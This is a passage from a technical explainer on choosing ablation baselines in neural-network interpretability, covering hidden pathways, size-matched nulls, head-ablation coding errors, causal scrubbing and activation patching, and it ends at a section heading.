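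Divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a network that receives four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and has three units:

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network predicts class A if the units add up to more than zero, and otherwise class B. Each class has two natural activations.

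| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B plus (mean of A − mean of B): (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Mean of A: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

Adding the difference between the class means to the first B activation changes the prediction to A. The new prediction comes entirely from unit 3, which is zero in every natural activation, so the experiment provides no evidence about how the network normally recognises class A.

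Mean ablation can also go wrong in the opposite direction in the same network. Suppose a researcher replaces an A activation with the mean of the two A activations. This keeps the information that the input belongs to class A and removes only which of the two kinds it is, which doesn't affect the correct answer. Yet the prediction changes to B, because the mean leaves units 1 and 2 exactly at their thresholds. A researcher who saw only the drop in accuracy might conclude that the ablation had removed the evidence for class A.

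### Testing detectors on planted pathways

In a real model, nobody knows which interventions succeed through a hidden pathway, so there is nothing to check a detector against. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. A planted unit computes

ReLU(u · x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP block and u is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the largest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt, so the unit outputs zero on all of those prompts and the model's answers do not change. An intervention that pushes x far enough along u switches the unit on, which changes the output.

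The tasks were choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, and choosing "he" or "she". Most interventions were meant to make the model give the answer for a paired prompt. Liu and Chen compared each intervention's result with the pathways on and off. If the model gave the intended answer only with the pathways on, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

They then tested how well various detectors could pick out these cases among all successful interventions. The scores below give the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. "Visible" pathways push individual neurons outside their usual range, while "in-range" pathways keep every neuron within its range and only the combination of values is unusual. Each entry shows the lowest and highest average across models and tasks.

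| Detector | Visible pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation, where the researcher intervened | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance (adjusted for how activations normally vary), same place | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Clamping later neurons to their usual ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving later activations towards similar natural ones, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

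Distance from natural activations was often worse than guessing at telling genuine successes from those produced through a planted pathway. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, typical-looking change decide the answer, while genuine successes often require a larger change.

The clamping test repeats the intervention while forcing each later MLP neuron to stay within the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer. If the answer's lead shrinks, it depended on activity outside that range. The test works well on visible pathways, but for the simplest of them, clamping is almost the same as switching the pathway off, so a high score is partly a result of the test's design. In-range pathways are a harder and more informative test, and no detector was reliable on them across all the models and tasks.

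These results cast doubt on simpler checks. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) describes a software library for studying reward models, which score answers during the training of language models. The library labels an intervention pernicious if both its Mahalanobis distance and its effect are large. But genuine interventions can also have large effects, and Mahalanobis distance was an inconsistent guide in Liu and Chen's experiments.

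Liu and Chen's experiments also bear on the worry that an optimal constant might activate a mechanism the model does not normally use. They used gradient descent to find a direction whose value they could swap between prompts to change the answer. When visible pathways were present on the pronoun task, they supplied more than half of the margin in 81–100% of this method's successes. Gradient descent will apparently use a hidden pathway when that is the easiest way to reduce the loss. The danger may be smaller with an optimal constant, which is more constrained because it is the same on every prompt and has to keep the model close to its normal output.

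Planted pathways do not show how common natural ones are. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions of the standard kinds depended heavily on out-of-range activity. The same test detected 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible planted pathways but at most 2.6% of those through in-range ones, so the low figure suggests only that visible natural pathways are rare. It also comes from interventions meant to switch the answer, so it may not apply to ablations.

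### Size-matched nulls

Even without knowing how an ablation affects the later layers, a researcher can ask whether the damage depends on the content that it removed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* introduces a control for this, which makes an equally large change at the same place but scrambles its content:

1. Record a block's output x, a vector with one number for each channel.
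2. Subtract x from the block's mean output x̄ over a reference set. The difference, Δ = x̄ − x, is the perturbation that mean ablation adds to the residual stream.
3. Shuffle the channels of Δ, or flip the signs of randomly chosen channels. Use the same shuffle or flips for every input.
4. Add the scrambled perturbation to x and run the rest of the model.
5. Compare the damage with that from the real mean ablation.

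For example, let x = (5, 1, 2) and x̄ = (3, 1, 3). The perturbation is (−2, 0, 1), with length √5. One shuffle turns it into (1, −2, 0), so the block's output becomes (6, −1, 2) instead of the mean. Flipping the sign of the original perturbation's first channel gives (2, 0, 1) and an output of (7, 1, 3). Both scrambled perturbations have length √5.

The content effect is the accuracy under the null minus the accuracy under the real ablation. It is positive if the real ablation lowers accuracy more than the null does, and close to zero if any perturbation of that size would have lowered it by about the same amount.

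### Results from image classifiers

MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process the pieces of an image in sequence. The MambaVision study tested three model sizes on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with ten shuffles for each block. It ran the same test on DeiT-Small and Swin-T, two classifiers with attention but no Mamba blocks, to check that the null could detect content.

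In MambaVision-T, the smallest model, the content effect averaged −0.016 percentage points over 12 blocks, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. The content effect of a single block reached 4.2 points in DeiT-Small and 1.0 points in Swin-T. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, for some individual blocks.

| Block | Real ablation | Shuffled null | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
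| MambaVision-T, most damaging attention block | 1.13 | 1.29 | −0.16 |
| MambaVision-T, last attention block | 0.23 | 0.04 | +0.19 |
| DeiT-Small, first layer | 1.36 | 10.11 | −8.75 |
| DeiT-Small, second layer | 9.66 | 5.44 | +4.22 |
| Swin-T, fourth block | 1.92 | 0.92 | +1.01 |
| Swin-T, last block | 0.81 | 2.06 | −1.25 |

The average for MambaVision-T is less informative than its narrow interval suggests, because positive and negative effects can cancel, as they do in Swin-T, where the average is only +0.07 points. The block-by-block results are better evidence. After correction for multiple tests, only the last attention block of MambaVision-T had a significant content effect, compared with seven of the 12 layers in DeiT-Small and eight of the 12 blocks in Swin-T.

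Of the MambaVision-T blocks in the table, the first has the highest ablation damage. The shuffled perturbation also did the most damage there, so the ranking doesn't show that this block computes something especially important. The damage seems to depend more on where the perturbation is applied. At two other blocks, shuffled perturbations of about the same size relative to the residual stream lowered accuracy by about 0.6 and 0.1 points.

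The content effects in MambaVision-T are small partly because ablation did little damage. Ablating one block did 0.34 points of damage on average, compared with 1.66 in Swin-T and 2.10 in DeiT-Small. The study therefore also divided the typical content effect by the typical damage, using root-mean-square averages and correcting for noise. A ratio of 0 means that the nulls reproduce the damage of every block, and a ratio of 1 means that the content effects are as large as the damage. The ratio was 0.20 for MambaVision-T, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small, and the larger MambaVision models had ratios of 0.42 and 0.25. So the content of MambaVision's blocks does not account for an unusually small share of the damage.

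This resilience comes partly from other blocks of the same type. Ablating all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T together lowered performance by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of their separate effects. Shuffled perturbations in all six lowered it by only 7.8 points, even when blocks in the same stage shared a shuffle so that their perturbations still reinforced one another. A single block can therefore have a content effect near zero even if the group as a whole is essential.

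The choice of reference set can also hide a content effect. In the study's test of MambaVision-T on images of 384 × 384 pixels instead of the usual 224 × 224, the average content effect was +0.23 points with means computed at the larger size and almost exactly zero with means computed at the usual size. The means from the usual size added an irrelevant shift to both the real and scrambled perturbations, which masked the difference between them.

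### Is a shuffled perturbation a fair comparison?

A shuffled perturbation can itself be unnatural. Shuffling preserves the overall size of the change, but it may put a large value into a channel that normally hardly varies. The null could then do more damage than the real ablation for reasons unrelated to content. This plausibly explains the result for the first layer of DeiT-Small, where the null caused a drop of 10.1 points and the real ablation a drop of 1.4. The negative content effect there is not evidence that the layer's content is unimportant.

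If shuffling also made the nulls too harsh in MambaVision, it could have hidden a real content effect. Sign flips avoid this problem because they preserve the size of the change in every channel. With sign flips, the average content effect for MambaVision-T was −0.005 points (90% interval −0.036 to +0.030). This supports the original result, but the sign-flip null is a weaker test because about half of the channels keep their signs. Half of the real perturbation therefore remains, which should make the damage more similar.

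A positive content effect can also have more than one cause. The null matches the size and place of the real perturbation but not its direction, and the later layers may be more sensitive to some directions than others. If mean ablation pushes the model in a sensitive direction, it will do more damage than the null whether or not the task needed the lost information. Comparing against the null also doesn't distinguish deletion from spoofing, since both depend on the direction of the change.

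Whether the real ablation does more damage than the null can depend on the measure of damage. In the last attention block of MambaVision-T, the real ablation reduced accuracy more, but the null reduced the log-probability of the correct class more.

### Zeroing the wrong numbers

An ablation can also disturb a different part of the model than the researcher intended. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such a mistake while auditing existing code for ablating heads in GPT-2 small.

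In each layer of GPT-2 small, the outputs of the 12 heads are concatenated into one vector. A matrix called the output projection then mixes them before the layer adds the result to the residual stream. To ablate one head, the researcher has to zero its slice of the vector before this mixing. The code that Huang audited zeroed a slice of the same length after the mixing, when every number could already contain contributions from all the heads.

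For example, suppose two heads output a and b, and the projection turns them into (a + b, a − b). Zeroing the first head before the projection gives (b, −b), which no longer depends on a, but zeroing the first number after the projection gives (0, a − b), which still depends on both heads.

Huang compared the two methods on a copying task. The model saw four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the correlation between the two sets of effects was only 0.057, and no head was among the five most important under both methods. Huang found that the methods disagreed similarly in DistilGPT2, a smaller model from the same family.

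With the corrected method, Huang tested whether the top five heads mattered more than others, using half of the 200 copying examples to select the heads and the other half to test them. Huang measured log-probability because GPT-2 small copied 99.5% of the words correctly, and a drop in the right word's probability might not change that figure. Ablating one of the five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which corresponds to cutting its probability by about a third.

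Huang compared this with two controls, each using 1,000 random sets of five heads. The random control drew from all 144 heads and had an average effect of 0.029. The layer-matched control took the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set but excluded the selected heads. It tested whether any heads in those layers would do as much damage, which was a serious concern because four of the five selected heads were in the first two layers. Its average effect was 0.051. The selected heads had a larger effect than every set in both controls.

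The heads may not be specific to copying, however. Ablating them damaged copying more than simple addition, by 0.139, but about 8% of random sets showed at least as large a difference. In a larger run of 500 examples, the difference fell to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets showed one at least as large. The five heads clearly affect copying, but they may do so by supporting processing that many tasks need.

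### When a second baseline is not enough

Changing the baseline can reveal damage from a bad replacement value, as comparing zeros with optimal constants did. A second baseline may also reveal a hidden pathway that only the first one activated, but matching results from the two baselines do not rule one out.

A fragile location is much harder to detect this way, because every baseline disturbs the same place. The MambaVision study also tried resample ablation, replacing each block's output with its output on another image. Resample ablation ranked MambaVision-T's 12 blocks almost the same as mean ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Without the null, this agreement would look like good evidence that the ranking reflects what the blocks compute.

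Resampling did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven blocks and significantly less in none. Part of the reason may be that resampling changes activations more. If activations vary around their mean with variance σ², replacing one with the mean makes a squared change of σ² on average. Replacing it with another random activation makes a squared change of 2σ², because both values vary, so the typical perturbation is about √2 times as long. A difference between mean and resample ablation can therefore come from the size of the perturbation alone.

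A coding error like the one Huang found needs a different check, because inserting means or resampled values after the output projection would still overwrite a mixture of heads. The results could agree with each other and all be wrong. Huang's code tests that only the chosen head's slice changes before the projection, and that removing the ablation restores the original output exactly.

Matched controls have the opposite weakness, because they usually use the same baseline as the experiment they check. Huang zeroed both the selected heads and the control heads, and matched the controls by number and layer but not by how much zeroing changed their values. Some of the five heads may therefore have ranked highly because their usual values were far from zero, and mean ablation could reveal this.

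## Choosing the baseline from the causal claim

Extra baselines and matched controls can show that a result is fragile, but the choice of baseline depends on the claim under test. Researchers can match the baseline to the claim by using the rule that mean ablation removes whatever varies across the reference set and keeps whatever is constant. Miller and colleagues state the same rule for resampling.

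Suppose a head writes two numbers. The first is 2 on English prompts and −2 on French ones, and the second is 1 when the answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John". On an English prompt with the answer "Mary", the head writes (2, 1). If the reference set is all English, with equal numbers of both answers, mean ablation replaces this with (2, 0), which keeps the language and removes the name. If half of the reference set is French and the answers are still balanced, the mean is (0, 0), which removes both. Zero ablation also inserts (0, 0), so here it is equivalent to mean ablation with the mixed reference set, but not with the English one.

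The rule is exact for resampling, because every replacement comes from a member of the reference set and so has whatever all the members share. It is less reliable for means. In the two-name example, every real activation was one unit from 4, but the mean was exactly 4, so it did not keep this shared property.

### One model with two correct circuits

Miller and colleagues demonstrate the rule on X-Proportion, a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known. A tool called Tracr compiled its weights from a short program, with no training. At each position, the model outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. Only the first layer's MLP block and the second layer's head contribute to the output.

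An edge also runs from the input directly to that head, which uses it only to find the position of each token. Position information is the same in every sequence, so resampling the edge from another sequence preserves it, while zero ablation removes it. The correct circuit therefore includes the edge under zero ablation but not under resampling.

Conmy and colleagues had earlier used this model to test three circuit-finding algorithms. They counted the edge as part of the correct circuit, but all three algorithms used resampling or an approximation to it, and none fully recovered that circuit. When Miller and colleagues changed the expected answer to the circuit that is correct under resampling, all three recovered it perfectly, both on this model and on a second compiled model that reverses a list. They had also changed two of the algorithms to score edges instead of whole nodes, so the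 baseline may not explain all of the improvement. The third algorithm, ACDC, already worked on edges, so the change of baseline seems enough to explain its improvement.

Neither circuit is the true one until somebody decides whether working out the positions is part of the task.

Researchers who looked for circuits in Gemma 9B, a Google language model, chose mean ablation for a similar reason. They built their circuits from sparse features, learned directions in a model's activations that each tend to stand for one concept. Every prompt in their code task was Python, so under mean ablation the circuit did not need a feature for "is Python". Under zero ablation, it would have needed that feature and everything else the prompts had in common. A circuit found with mean ablation explains how the model completes the code *given* that it is Python, and the claim should include that condition.

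### From a claim to a baseline

"This head matters for IOI" is too vague to test. The following steps turn a claim like this into an experiment:

1. Write out the claim with its component, behaviour, metric, input population and contrast. The contrast is the answer to "rather than what?"
2. List everything that must stay the same when the replacement goes in.
3. Choose a reference set in which those things are constant and the contrast varies.
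4. Run the model with the baseline in place and look at what it outputs.

Even a claim about a whole circuit may need to be split into several. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) separates three claims: that the circuit preserves the behaviour, that the behaviour is localised in it, and that it contains nothing unnecessary.

The component determines where to ablate. Miller and colleagues recommend ablating edges if the circuit consists of edges, and ablating at particular token positions if the circuit specifies them.

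The metric has to be sensitive to the contrast. The total probability of all names can show whether a head helps the model produce a name instead of some other word, but the logit difference cannot, because it is unaffected by anything that raises both names' logits equally.

The input population matters because a component may do different jobs on different inputs, as *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) points out. A narrow population can also make a wrong circuit look correct. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) searched for circuits on simplified IOI prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun has to match the first name. The two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the right pronoun by reversing the gender of the second name. Many of the circuits did this. When both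 names had the same gender, they gave the right pronoun almost no probability, while the full model completed 81% of the prompts correctly.

The ablated model's output can reveal that a baseline has done something unintended. Miller and colleagues studied a task in which Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, names which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it was right about 33% of the time, as expected from guessing. When they inserted activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%, because the replacement always supported a wrong answer.

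Accuracy is not always enough for this check. If the other athlete came at random from three equally common sports, the ablated model could follow the wrong prompt every time and still be right a third of the time, as often as if it were guessing. Its loss would be much higher than a guessing model's, though, because it would be confidently wrong the other two thirds of the time.

### Four claims about the IOI task

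The table applies the procedure to claims that are easy to confuse.

| Claim | Rather than what? | What stays constant | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head helps to produce a name at all | Another kind of word | The head's usual output on text | Mean or resample over general text |
| The head carries which name repeats | The other name, or neither | The template, place, object and candidate names | Counterfactual prompts that differ only in the repetition |
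| The task needs input-specific information from the head | One fixed value on every prompt | Whatever is the same for all IOI prompts | Optimal constant |
| The circuit reproduces the behaviour from scratch | Help from the rest of the model | Only the circuit | Zeros everywhere else |

A mean over IOI prompts or the ABC set cannot test whether the head helps to produce a name, because every prompt calls for a name and the mean keeps that information. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if the circuit should include only the mechanism that selects the right name. Their advice assumes a mean over task-like prompts. Like zero ablation, a mean over general text removes the information that a name should come next, but it keeps the head's usual offset, so it is preferable to zero for a single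 head. A researcher should also ablate the head on prompts that call for a verb or a number. If performance falls just as much there, the head is not specific to names.

Testing which name repeats takes more care because the ABC set both removes the repetition and replaces the names. The researcher can keep the names and rearrange them instead. The table shows some prompts that could supply a replacement for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

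| Names in order | Repeated name | Its place in the opening pair | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John (original) | John | second | none |
| Mary, John, Mary | Mary | first | name and place |
| John, Mary, Mary | Mary | second | name only |
| John, Mary, John | John | first | place only |
| Mary, John, Naomi | none | none | no repetition |

Wang and colleagues found that part of the model's signal concerns the position of the repeated name's earlier occurrence. If a head at the third name carries only that position, replacing its activation on "Mary, John, John" with one from "John, Mary, Mary" should change nothing, since the repeated name is still second in the pair. An activation from "John, Mary, John" should make later heads attend less to the first name, which in the original prompt is Mary, the correct answer. A head that carried only the name's identity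 would give the opposite results. The most obvious swap, "Mary, John, Mary", can't distinguish the two kinds of head because it changes both position and identity.

Testing the claim that the task needs input-specific information from the head calls for a total ablation, and Li and Janson's optimal constant is the natural choice. Using the mean over the task takes less compute, but the result is conclusive only if the model still does well, which refutes the claim. If the model does poorly, another constant might have worked better.

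Testing the claim that a circuit reproduces the behaviour from scratch requires zero ablation, because mean-ablated components would still supply everything that is constant, such as positions in the X-Proportion model. "From scratch" still needs a definition, since the experiment usually leaves the model's embeddings, biases and normalisation in place. As in the two-name example, the result may also depend on where the model stores its constants.

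### Removing evidence and reversing it

In the sports task, one baseline removes the evidence for an answer, while another supplies evidence for a different answer. IOI researchers can likewise replace the names with unrelated ones or make the other name correct.

Suppose a component adds 2 to the logit difference, the rest of the model adds 1, and the effects simply add up.

| Replacement | Component's contribution | Total logit difference | Answer |
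|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | +3 | right |
| Unrelated names | 0 | +1 | right |
| Swapped names | −2 | −1 | wrong |

The swap lowers the logit difference by 4, twice as much as removal does. The model still gets the right answer when the component supplies no evidence, but a researcher who read the swap as a test of necessity would wrongly conclude that the model cannot do the task without the component.

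The swap is the better experiment for some claims. General damage to the model would tend to weaken its preference between the names, but would not normally make it prefer the other name. So if an activation from a swapped prompt reliably makes the model choose the other name, this is good evidence that the component can carry information about which name to choose. However, a hidden pathway could produce the same result, as it did in Liu and Chen's experiments.

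### Causal scrubbing

A claim about a whole mechanism may need a different reference set for each component. *Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) introduced a method that derives these sets from the hypothesis. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small graph of the proposed algorithm and matches each step to a part of the model. If a step has the same value on two inputs, the matching part's activations on those inputs should be interchangeable. If a part matches no step, its activation on any input should work as a replacement.

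In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) build a theoretical foundation for the field on the idea of a simple algorithm that faithfully summarises a model.

In Redwood Research's example, a model receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B checks whether the second is greater than 3, and component D checks whether either condition holds. Component C and the third number do not matter. For the input (5, 6, 7), one run of causal scrubbing could go as follows:

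1. D is true for this input, so draw another input for which D is true, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. A is true for (8, 0, 4), so draw an input on which A is true, such as (9, 1, 2), and use it for A.
3. B is false for (8, 0, 4), so draw an input on which B is false, such as (2, 1, 8), and use it for B.
4. C does not matter, so use any input, such as (1, 7, 3).
5. Compute D from these activations of A, B and C, and compute the model's output from D.

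The full method also replaces activations earlier in the model. A is supposed to depend only on the first number, so it receives the 9 with second and third numbers from yet another input. The researcher repeats this many times and compares the average loss with the original model's. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should hardly change, even though almost every activation comes from a different input.

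### The case for resampling

Redwood Research arrived at resampling by asking what it means to say that a component does not matter. Plausibly, it means that the model may rely on the component's usual range of outputs, but not on any connection between those outputs and the current input. Resampling fits this claim because it breaks the connection while keeping the range. If the claim instead meant that nothing used the component's output, one could replace the output with enormous numbers. This would break the model, but hardly anyone means the claim so literally.

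An appendix to *Causal scrubbing* also objects to zero and mean ablation because both can create off-distribution activations, whose effects can be arbitrary. Suppose a component is irrelevant to a model that predicts a quantity, but setting it to its mean happens to raise every prediction. The ablation will then improve performance on inputs where the model usually guesses too low, and make the component look important on inputs where it guesses too high.

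Another example in the appendix concerns a model that normally uses modules M1 and M2 but has learned, through training with dropout, to use M3 whenever M2 outputs zero. If M2's mean is also zero, both zero and mean ablation activate this backup, so performance hardly falls and M2 looks irrelevant. Resampling M2 does not activate the backup, so the model uses the wrong information and performs worse. This is good evidence against the claim that the model does not use M2 on ordinary inputs, but zero ablation gives the right answer if the question is whether the model can perform well without M2.

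In causal scrubbing, researchers must also choose whether to replace all the components that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant using one input, or to use a different input for each. Using separate inputs tests a stronger hypothesis, because it also breaks any relationships among the components. By default, Redwood Research uses one input for all the irrelevant components that feed directly into the same important component. Using a separate input for every component could create combinations that the model never produces, and it would make the result depend on how the researcher had divided the model into parts.

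A hypothesis can pass the test and still be wrong, because the test checks which inputs are interchangeable, and different algorithms may treat the same inputs as interchangeable. Averaging the loss can also hide errors. If a model's losses on two inputs are 0.2 and 0.6, and scrubbing changes them to 0.6 and 0.2, the average stays at 0.4 although the model now behaves differently on both. Looking at the loss on each input would reveal this.

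### Why the weight-sparse study used means

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* was inspired by causal scrubbing but used a weaker test. The study trained small transformers on Python code, with most of their weights fixed at zero so that each neuron had few connections. For each of 20 simple coding tasks, it searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do the task while all other nodes were frozen at their mean activations over the training data. Because all the training data was Python, these means keep the information that the input is Python but remove details that vary between programs.

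The study considered two alternatives to mean ablation. Causal scrubbing requires that setting an irrelevant node to any value it takes on the training data doesn't disrupt the model's behavior. In early experiments, this requirement was much harder to satisfy than the one set by mean ablation. Replacing activations with those from a paired prompt made it too easy to get a good score.

For example, in one of the tasks the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string, so that it can continue with ".add" or "+=". The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name but give it a different type, so copying an activation from the other prompt changes the type but not the name. A search based on these pairs therefore misses the part of the circuit that carries the variable's name to the end of the prompt, even though the model needs that part to look up the type. Replacing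 an activation with its mean over the training data removes the name, because different pairs use different names, so the circuit has to include the part that carries it.

The study's defence of mean ablation is that an off-distribution value should harm a circuit much more often than it helps. Mean ablation would then make circuits look worse than they are, which is the safer error. This argument is plausible for a circuit fixed in advance, but less convincing when an algorithm chooses which nodes to ablate to keep the loss low, because the algorithm can select the rare combinations of ablated nodes that help.

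*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* gives some reason to worry about this. It repeated the search on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue phrases like "when rita went to the woods," with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. A circuit of about 30 nodes was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version, with "she" and "he", needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss. But these circuits were found using zero ablation, so they are only indirect evidence about mean ablation.

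The replication had switched to zero ablation because it usually gave much smaller circuits. Its author later thought that mean ablation might have produced more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. A commenter on the post reported that mean ablation had generally given smaller circuits in other experiments. A smaller circuit is a poor reason for choosing a baseline, because the search may have found a better way to exploit the replacement values.

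*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* calls for some variant of causal scrubbing before anyone has full confidence in its circuits, and does not claim that mean ablation is sufficient. The replication also favours that direction but suggests that causal scrubbing may be too strict.

### Does a clear question fix the baseline?

Miller and colleagues conclude that there is often no clearly correct way to ablate. In a forum discussion of their results, a commenter objected that a clear enough question always has a correct ablation, such as zero ablation for reproducing a behaviour from scratch. The commenter also doubted that anyone would want mean ablation except as an approximation to resampling that takes less compute.

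One of the paper's authors accepted the point about clear questions, but not the one about means. A single resampled run costs no more than a mean-ablated one, and a resampled activation pushes the model towards one particular wrong answer. The commenter then explained that the comparison was with the average result over many resampled inputs. If f is the model's output, x the information that remains and Y the activation from a random prompt, the two quantities are

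average over resampled runs = E[f(x, Y)]

mean ablation = f(x, E[Y])

They are equal if f is linear in Y and Y is independent of x, but not in general. In the two-name example, averaging the model's *probabilities* over the resampled runs gives the correct name a probability of 50%, just as mean ablation does, so the log loss of that average is also 0.693. Averaging the *losses* instead gives 0.813, which is higher because log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily.

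So the mean can approximate the averaged prediction well but not the averaged loss. It can fail to approximate either if it creates a state that never occurs on real prompts. The commenter is right that using a mean needs some justification. But a researcher may also want a mean in order to test the same value on every prompt, which resampling never does.

The broader claim, that a clear question always fixes the ablation, holds up well for the X-Proportion model, where deciding whether finding positions is part of the task determines whether the circuit should include the edge. In real models, an apparently clear question often only narrows the choice. For example, "Does this head carry information about which name repeats?" rules out replacing activations with zeros or with means over general text. But it doesn't determine which names to use in the replacement prompts, whether to draw one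 prompt or average over many, or whether two ablated heads should take their activations from the same prompt.

If we call a question unclear whenever it leaves a detail of the experiment open, the claim that a clear question determines the baseline is true by definition and gives little guidance. It is more useful to make the choices that the question does determine, then test whether the remaining choices change the answer.

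### Claims with no good counterfactual input

Some claims have no natural partner prompt. One task in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* was to choose between a question mark and a full stop at the end of ordinary sentences from the training data. "Why do you want that key?" and "That is why I want the key." need different punctuation, but they also differ in length and in the word at almost every position. If patching an activation from one sentence into the other changes the predicted punctuation, any of these differences could be responsible.

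The researcher could instead write matched sentences that use the same words with the first two swapped, such as "Do you want that key?" and "You do want that key." The result would then apply only to questions formed by changing the word order, and the model might handle questions that begin with "why" differently.

New prompts cannot remove information that every possible input contains. Every token has a position, for example, so no prompt can include a token without one. Replacing an activation from the third position with one from the fifth gives the model a wrong position. This tests whether the model responds to position, not how it would perform without positional information. A researcher who knows where the activation encodes position can remove that part directly, but the result may be an internal state that no prompt produces.

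In such cases a total ablation can still test the broader claim that the model needs some input-specific information from a component. The baseline can be a mean over the punctuation task or an optimal constant, neither of which needs matched pairs. This ablation cannot show that the information is about whether the sentence is a question, because the component may also carry the sentence's length or first word. Unless a narrower experiment separates these, the evidence supports only the claim that the component supplies something the model uses to choose the punctuation.

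## Removing a signal and restoring it answer different questions

When a claim does have a natural partner prompt, the pair supports two experiments. For example, an IOI sentence can serve as the clean prompt and its ABC partner as the corrupted one. Every component has an activation on each prompt, and the researcher can copy activations from the clean run into the corrupted run or the other way around.

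In noising, also called counterfactual ablation, the model runs on the clean prompt, but the chosen component gets its activation from the corrupted prompt. If the answer gets worse, the component's clean activation was necessary for the original answer. In denoising, the model runs on the corrupted prompt, and the component gets its clean activation. If the right answer comes back, that activation was sufficient to restore it. The two experiments can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component, so running only one is not enough.

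### AND gates and OR gates

*How to use and interpret activation patching* explains the difference with logic gates. Suppose components A and B both output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the model gives the right answer when C = 1.

| Gate | Clean run | Corrupted run | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 AND 1 = 0 | 1 AND 0 = 0 |
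| C = A OR B | 1 | 0 | 0 OR 1 = 1 | 1 OR 0 = 1 |

In the AND gate, noising A breaks the behaviour but denoising A doesn't restore it, so A is necessary but not sufficient. In the OR gate, A is sufficient but not necessary, so a researcher who noised the inputs one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, even though noising both together breaks the behaviour.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds an ADDER gate, which sums the contributions of its inputs. If C = A + B, noising A lowers C from 2 to 1 and denoising A raises C from 0 to 1, so both experiments detect A. The paper proves that both methods recover complete ADDER gates, but only noising recovers complete AND gates and only denoising recovers complete OR gates.

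In transformers, an AND gate can arise when one component depends on another in an earlier layer. In an invented example from *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising one component at a time identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. So even if restoring a late component brings the answer back, earlier components may have been essential to producing its activation.

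### Four tests of a circuit

Miller and colleagues combine the two directions with a second choice, whether to patch the circuit or everything outside it, which gives four tests. The last two columns of the table apply them to a circuit that is wrong because it contains A and omits B.

| Prompt | Activations put in | Expected result for a correct circuit | A alone, AND gate | A alone, OR gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
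| Clean | Corrupted, in the circuit | Performance collapses | pass | fail |
| Clean | Corrupted, everywhere else | Performance holds up | fail | pass |
| Corrupted | Clean, in the circuit | Performance returns | fail | pass |
| Corrupted | Clean, everywhere else | Performance stays poor | pass | fail |

The second row is the usual test of faithfulness. It detects that half of the AND gate is missing, but it gives the incomplete OR circuit a perfect score.

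In this small example, the first and last tests put the gate in the same state, with A corrupted and B clean, so running both adds nothing. In a transformer they can differ, because unpatched components recompute their outputs. Noising the circuit changes the outputs of later heads outside it, whereas denoising everything outside the circuit holds those heads at their clean values.

The second and third tests can also give different results. Miller and colleagues point out that a clean activation restored to a circuit component also reaches later components along edges outside the circuit. Those edges may help restore the answer. Corrupting every edge outside the circuit during a clean run prevents this, so it is the stricter test of a circuit defined by its edges.

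### Natural indirect effects and interactions

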